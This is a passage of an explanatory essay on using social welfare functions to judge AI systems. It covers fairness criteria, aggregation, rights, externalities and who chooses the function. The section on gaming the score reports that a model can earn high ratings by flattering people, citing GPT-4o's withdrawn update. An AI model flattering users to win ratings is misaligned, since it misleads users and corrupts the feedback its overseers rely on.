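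Their welfare function ranks outcomes in the same order as the power mean. Each person has a starting utility and gains or loses some if selected, and the best policy selects the people whose selection raises welfare most. Under Nash welfare, for example, someone with a utility of 4 who would gain 2 comes before someone with a utility of 8 who would gain 3, because a 50 percent gain is larger than a 37.5 percent gain.

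In one scenario, members of a disadvantaged group start with lower utility and tend to gain somewhat less from selection than others. If the system selects 60 percent of all applicants, equal approval rates maximise welfare at an inequality aversion of about 0.83. At an aversion of 1, which is Nash welfare, the disadvantaged group should have the higher approval rate. Demographic parity, which requires equal rates, can therefore give a disadvantaged group a lower approval rate than a moderate concern for the worse off would justify.

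Requiring equal approval rates can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In another scenario, being selected would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, as when someone who can't repay a mortgage loses their home. If the lender approves 80 percent of all applicants, equal approval rates would mean lending to some of the people a loan would harm, which no level of inequality aversion justifies.

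When there are exactly as many places as qualified people, a system can satisfy equalised odds only by selecting all the qualified people and no one else, so the criterion adds nothing to a requirement of perfect accuracy. Equalised odds is more useful when places are scarce, which is when predictive rate parity is least useful, because nearly everyone selected is qualified anyway.

These results come from invented utilities, and Chen and colleagues assume their welfare function without defending it. They show that parity and welfare can diverge, but not which matters more when they do. Parity measures are also more practical in one respect, because a regulator can check approval rates from a lender's records, which don't show applicants' starting utilities. And if a lender rejects qualified people because of their ethnicity, it wrongs them even if they all get equally good loans elsewhere.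 A welfare score based on final outcomes would miss this.

Maximising welfare sometimes also brings groups closer to parity, as in a mortgage example in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021). Rosenfeld and Xu add that equal approval rates may achieve little in practice if members of a minority don't apply because they doubt it is worthwhile.

### Small gains for many and a grave loss for one

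A person may reasonably accept a painful visit to the dentist to have healthier teeth later. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where the person who suffers the loss isn't the one who benefits, and so fail to take seriously the fact that people are separate. Robert Nozick similarly wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no "social entity" that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, only individual people.

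In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no individual viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

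An AI product could present the same choice. Suppose a million people each get a utility of 5 from an assistant, and an update would raise this to 5.01. The update would also lower one other user's utility from 5 to 0.1, because the assistant would reveal her address to a violent former partner. The others gain 10,000 points in total and she loses 4.9, so the update raises the average. It also raises Nash welfare. It lowers a power mean only if inequality aversion is above about 3.1, and with ten million users the threshold rises to about 3.8. At any finite level of inequality aversion, enough small gains can outweigh her loss.

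Scoring by the minimum rules out the update, but it would also rule out one that took 0.01 points from the worst-off user and gave everyone else 3. A floor is less extreme. With a floor of 1, the developer could not release the update in this form but could still maximise the average among versions that keep everybody above 1. However, someone has to choose the floor, and it doesn't prevent a user from falling from 5 to 1.1.

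Some philosophers prefer *limited aggregation*, which lets smaller claims count against a larger one only if they are large enough to be relevant to it. On this view, no number of interrupted football matches outweighs Jones's pain, but many broken arms might. One possible rule is that a loss is relevant if it is at least half as large as the one it competes with.

This rule can produce a circular ranking. Suppose we can prevent one loss of 10 points, three losses of 5 points or seven losses of 2.5 points. The three losses are relevant to the single loss of 10 and add up to 15, so preventing them is better. The seven losses are relevant to the three and add up to 17.5, so preventing the seven is better than preventing the three. But a loss of 2.5 isn't relevant to a loss of 10, so preventing the single loss is better than preventing the seven. A welfare function gives each option one number,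 and a ranking by number can't be circular, so no welfare function can reproduce all three judgements. Supporters of limited aggregation can avoid the circle by considering all the options at once, but then adding or removing an option can change how the others compare.

Defenders of aggregation can point out that a small average gain may include large gains for some people. The update's 10,000 points could come from 2,000 people gaining 5 points each, perhaps because the assistant now recognises early signs of a stroke. Scanlon's objection to adding up trivial benefits doesn't apply to gains of that size, so the developer has to look at the whole utility profile before deciding whether it applies to the update.

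It also matters whether anyone can tell in advance who will lose. If each user faced a one-in-a-million risk of the loss and the same small gain otherwise, everybody might reasonably accept the update, as people accept small risks when they travel by road. A developer who already knows which user is in danger can't defend the update this way.

### Rights and the liberal paradox

Most people would say that the woman in the last example has a right to keep her address private, and that this right isn't just another benefit to weigh against other people's convenience. A welfare function uses only utilities, so it cannot distinguish a loss that violates a right from an equally large loss that doesn't. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues that research on AI fairness is mostly utilitarian and should turn to deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties instead of by results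 alone.

Sen's liberal paradox shows that individual rights can conflict even with preferences that everyone shares. No method of collective choice can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity, and let each of at least two people decide one matter that concerns only that person. Sen illustrated this with the story of Lewd and Prude, and a similar case could arise at work.

A company has one licence for an AI coach that reads an employee's private messages and gives advice. Ana would hate to use it, but she thinks Ben would follow its advice too readily, so she would rather take the licence herself than let him have it. Ben would like to use the coach but thinks Ana needs it more.

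| Who gets the coach | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 9 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 |
| Nobody | 9 | 2 |

If each employee may decide whether software reads their own messages, Ana refuses the coach and Ben accepts it, though both would rather Ana had it than Ben. Her right ranks "nobody" above "Ana", his right ranks "Ben" above "nobody", and their shared preference ranks "Ana" above "Ben". The average, Nash welfare and the minimum all pick "Ana", so using any of these measures would mean the company reads her messages against her will.

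One reply is to leave out preferences about other people. Suppose Ana's utility is 9 if the coach leaves her messages alone and 4 if it reads them, while Ben's is 8 if he has the coach and 3 if he doesn't. All three functions then give the coach to Ben, which is what the two would choose for themselves. But this result depends on the particular numbers. If Ben gained enough from what the coach found in Ana's messages, the average would again be higher if the coach read them.

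Nozick treated rights as "side constraints". A developer following this approach first removes every option that violates somebody's rights and then uses a welfare function to choose among the rest. Korinek and Balwit describe rights as a way for a society to record the points on which it agrees while leaving people free on others. Their examples are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection law. They note that a developer could instead lower the welfare score for each violation, but that the size of the deduction is hard to determine. Any finite deduction also lets a large enough total gain justify the violation.

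Constraints also leave hard cases. One person's freedom to make satire with an image generator can conflict with another's claim not to appear in fake photographs, and somebody has to decide which right gives way. Nozick himself left open whether a right may be violated when that is the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Norms and claims instead of preferences

Other critics object to what welfare scores usually measure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their average answer may be a good measure of their enjoyment, but it doesn't show whether producing the stories is fair to the writers. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, based on Scanlon's idea that people may reject principles they have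 good reason not to accept.

Many of the judgements that developers collect are about something other than the rater's own welfare, often whether an answer is harmful or truthful. If most annotators fail to recognise an antisemitic stereotype, averaging their judgements will train the model to overlook it too. The researchers say it may be better to ask the people such answers would harm most directly, who also tend to know more about the harm.

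They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. People may find it easier to agree on such standards than on a scale that ranks every outcome for everyone. The standards also don't require any company to be impartially benevolent, because each party can see what it gains from cooperation.

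When the parties can't agree, Tan and colleagues suggest following the rules the parties *would* agree to. Each party could also run its own system if it hardly affects other people. Tan and colleagues admit that disagreement is more dangerous when systems do harm outsiders, and they hope the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

Some of their objections to adding up preferences apply less to modest uses of a welfare score. They argue, for example, that planning for the whole of humanity would be computationally intractable and would concentrate too much power in one system, but a developer who compares three chatbots isn't planning for humanity. Negotiation has weaknesses too. Parties with more power may get better terms, and a developer who relies on hypothetical agreement can too easily assume that absent people would consent.

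The two approaches can also work together. Tan and colleagues accept that preferences provide information about what people value, and they distinguish the rule a developer uses to combine judgements from the final standard of what is right. Negotiators would still want to know how each proposal affects each group, and they could learn this from a utility profile.

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process. They think "helpful, honest and harmless", a common description of the aims of alignment, gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties. It also doesn't justify the system to the people it affects, who may have very different beliefs about what is valuable. This builds on Gabriel's argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020)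 that the main task is to find fair principles people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, not to discover which moral theory is true.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that a fair procedure should respect people's claims in proportion to their strength. It also argues for using randomness to do so.

The table applies these ideas to the three-system example.

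| Approach | Choice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow only rankings that everyone shares | None | All three comparisons |
| Follow rankings that 90% of people share | B over C | A or B |
| Minimise the largest complaint that any one person has | B, if only the size of a loss matters | How much a complaint gains from being badly off |
| Require that everyone gain over having no system | B, if the groups would otherwise have 6, 5 and 2 | Which system to choose if everyone gains from all three |
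| Set a standard for the system's role | Any system that meets the standard | What the standard is, and which passing system to choose |
| Respect claims in proportion to their strength | A lottery between the systems | How to measure the strength of a claim |

The first two rows use Korinek and Balwit's proposal for societies that disagree. They suggest that AI systems should follow a *partial ordering*, which ranks two options only if people generally agree on their order, and that near-universal agreement may be enough. Since 90 of the 100 people prefer B to C, a 90 percent standard rules C out. But near-universal agreement may mean only that the dissenters are few. Here, the 10 who disagree are the worst-off people under B, and each would have 3 points less than under C.

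B narrowly wins if we compare the largest individual complaint against each system, which is close to Scanlon's view. That complaint is 3 points against B and 4 against both A and C. But the complaint against B comes from people with a utility of 3, while the one against C comes from people with a utility of 5. If complaints are stronger when they come from people who are badly off, C could be the easiest system to justify to everyone.

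For the lottery, one could measure a person's claim by how much they would gain if their worst system were replaced by their best. This gain is 4 points for each of the 60, 3 for each of the 30 and 4 for each of the 10. If each system's chance is proportional to the total claims of the group that favors it, A gets a 65 percent chance, B 24 percent and C 11 percent. The 10 then have an expected utility of about 2.7, lower than the 3 they would get if everyone used B. The lottery gives their claims proportional influence, but they might well prefer the compromise.

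A standard depends most on what the system is for. If the system helps people apply for state benefits, the standard might be that every eligible person can complete a claim, and a utility of 3 might be too low. If it helps people write stories, there may be no reason for all 100 to share one system. When several systems meet the standard and the developer can afford only one, the developer could use a welfare function to choose among them, because the standard alone doesn't rank them.

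### People who never use the system

User ratings can rise while a system does no good overall. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and each has a 10 percent chance. Half of them start using an AI tool that makes their applications more persuasive, which raises their chance to 15 percent and lowers the other half's to 5 percent. The users rate the tool highly, but there are still only 10 jobs. If everybody then adopts it, each person's chance returns to 10 percent, and they have all spent time or money on the tool.

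Economists call such effects on other people *externalities*. Korinek and Balwit list surveillance, the manipulation of buyers, unfair discrimination and falling wages among the harms that AI systems can impose on others. A system can also have large external benefits, for instance by helping scientists make discoveries. Korinek and Balwit argue that a system should reflect the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose. They don't recommend eliminating every external harm, since a system that displaces some jobs may still be worthwhile.

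A welfare function can include people who don't use the system, as long as someone can estimate their utility. They are left out because companies have ratings from their users but usually no contact with the people those users compete with, write to or make decisions about. Someone who loses a job to an applicant who used the system may never learn why, so a survey wouldn't reveal the harm either. It would be more informative to run an experiment that introduces the system in some places but not others and measures employment among everyone in both.

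Deciding whom to count is also a moral and political choice. A system can serve a company's workers, shareholders and suppliers by taking customers from a competitor, so whether it is socially aligned depends on how wide a group is considered. Korinek and Balwit expect people in larger groups to agree on less. If a developer includes everyone affected, the score will therefore be more complete, but more people will dispute it.

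### Gaming the score

People who know that their ratings influence a decision have a reason to exaggerate. Rosenfeld and Xu make this point about systems that give more accurate predictions to people who say they need them more. Only the users know how much they value accuracy, so each of them can gain by overstating it.

In the three-system example, a small exaggeration is enough to change the winner. If the 30 people who prefer B rated A at 3 instead of 4, A's average would fall to 6.50, below B's 6.60, and B would win. The 60 people who prefer A could respond by rating B at 0. If everyone gave their favourite system 10 and the others 0, the averages would be 6, 3 and 1, which is the same information as a count of first choices. The scores would no longer show how strongly people feel, which is their only advantage over votes.

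Functions that protect the worst-off are easier to manipulate. Under the minimum, one of the 60 people could make A win, with a minimum of 2, by rating B and C at 0. A floor similarly lets anyone veto a system by reporting a utility below the floor. The lowest reports most need checking because they affect the result most under these functions.

Voting methods can have the same problem. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any voting method that doesn't use chance and can select at least three options either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards dishonest voting. The random dictator rule gives voters no reason to lie, but it ignores how strongly they feel. Developers can also rely on measured outcomes, such as whether a claimant received the right payment, which users can't change just by giving a different rating.

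Developers have their own reasons to manipulate a published score. Rosenfeld and Xu mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. A model can earn high ratings by flattering people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

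Companies can also test many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be too high by about two standard errors on average. An independent evaluator could prevent this by testing the chosen version again on new users. Keeping the welfare function secret would also make it harder to game, but then the people it affects couldn't check or challenge it.

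### Who chooses the function?

Whoever sets the welfare function and its weights decides which group a system favours. At present this is usually the developer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) observes that most alignment work follows either policies that companies write or preferences that users reveal. In a thought experiment by Korinek and Balwit, even a perfect altruist who runs an AI system for society's benefit becomes a dictator if the altruist is mistaken about what society wants or if society changes its mind.

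Letting the public choose the function is difficult because people who have seen the utilities can vote for whichever function favors their preferred system. In the three-system example, 60 of the 100 people would vote for the average, 30 for Nash welfare and 10 for the minimum, which only repeats their disagreement about the systems. To avoid this, people would have to choose a function behind a veil of ignorance, as participants chose principles in the experiments by Weidinger and colleagues.

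Another possibility is to ask people for general principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Such rules can require a system to treat people fairly, but they don't specify a value of p. A citizens' assembly might get closer to a specific value if it saw worked examples with the names of the groups removed.

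A decision can be legitimate even if the public didn't choose it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that people accept many controversial decisions by officials they didn't elect, such as those who run public health services. It says they do so because elected bodies indirectly oversee these officials, and because the officials can justify their decisions in ways that allow people to contest them. It suggests that AI systems should meet the same conditions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise argues that institutions must settle how to set a system's objectives and how affected communities can contest them. Contesting works best when there is a particular decision to appeal against, such as a rejected benefit claim. An effect like political polarisation is harder to contest because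 no single decision causes it.

Publishing the welfare function could make a decision easier to contest. A claimant who knew that an agency had used the plain average could ask why it gave no extra weight to people whom a wrongful rejection would seriously harm. Without a stated function, the claimant would first have to work out what the system was meant to achieve.

Researchers can sometimes recover an unstated function from past decisions. Somebody who chooses B from the three systems is acting as if p were between about −3.8 and 0.62. Suppose the same person then chooses between a system that gives half the population 9 and half 4, and one that gives everyone 6. Nash welfare (p = 0) ranks the two equally, so choosing the unequal system narrows the range to between 0 and 0.62. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi et al., 2024) develops this approach and proves that researchers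 can learn a power mean from a manageable number of such comparisons, even when the decision maker is somewhat inconsistent.

The welfare weights implied by a decision can surprise the people who made it. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave money to poor families. The programme gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also benefited more than others. Once the researchers accounted for the larger benefit, the programme's choices implied a *lower* welfare weight for indigenous households.

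A welfare function learned from past decisions describes what decision makers did, including any prejudice or carelessness. It also depends on accurate utilities, because an error in estimating how much a group benefits will look like a difference in the weight given to that group. The method is therefore better for auditing past decisions than for choosing a function for future systems.
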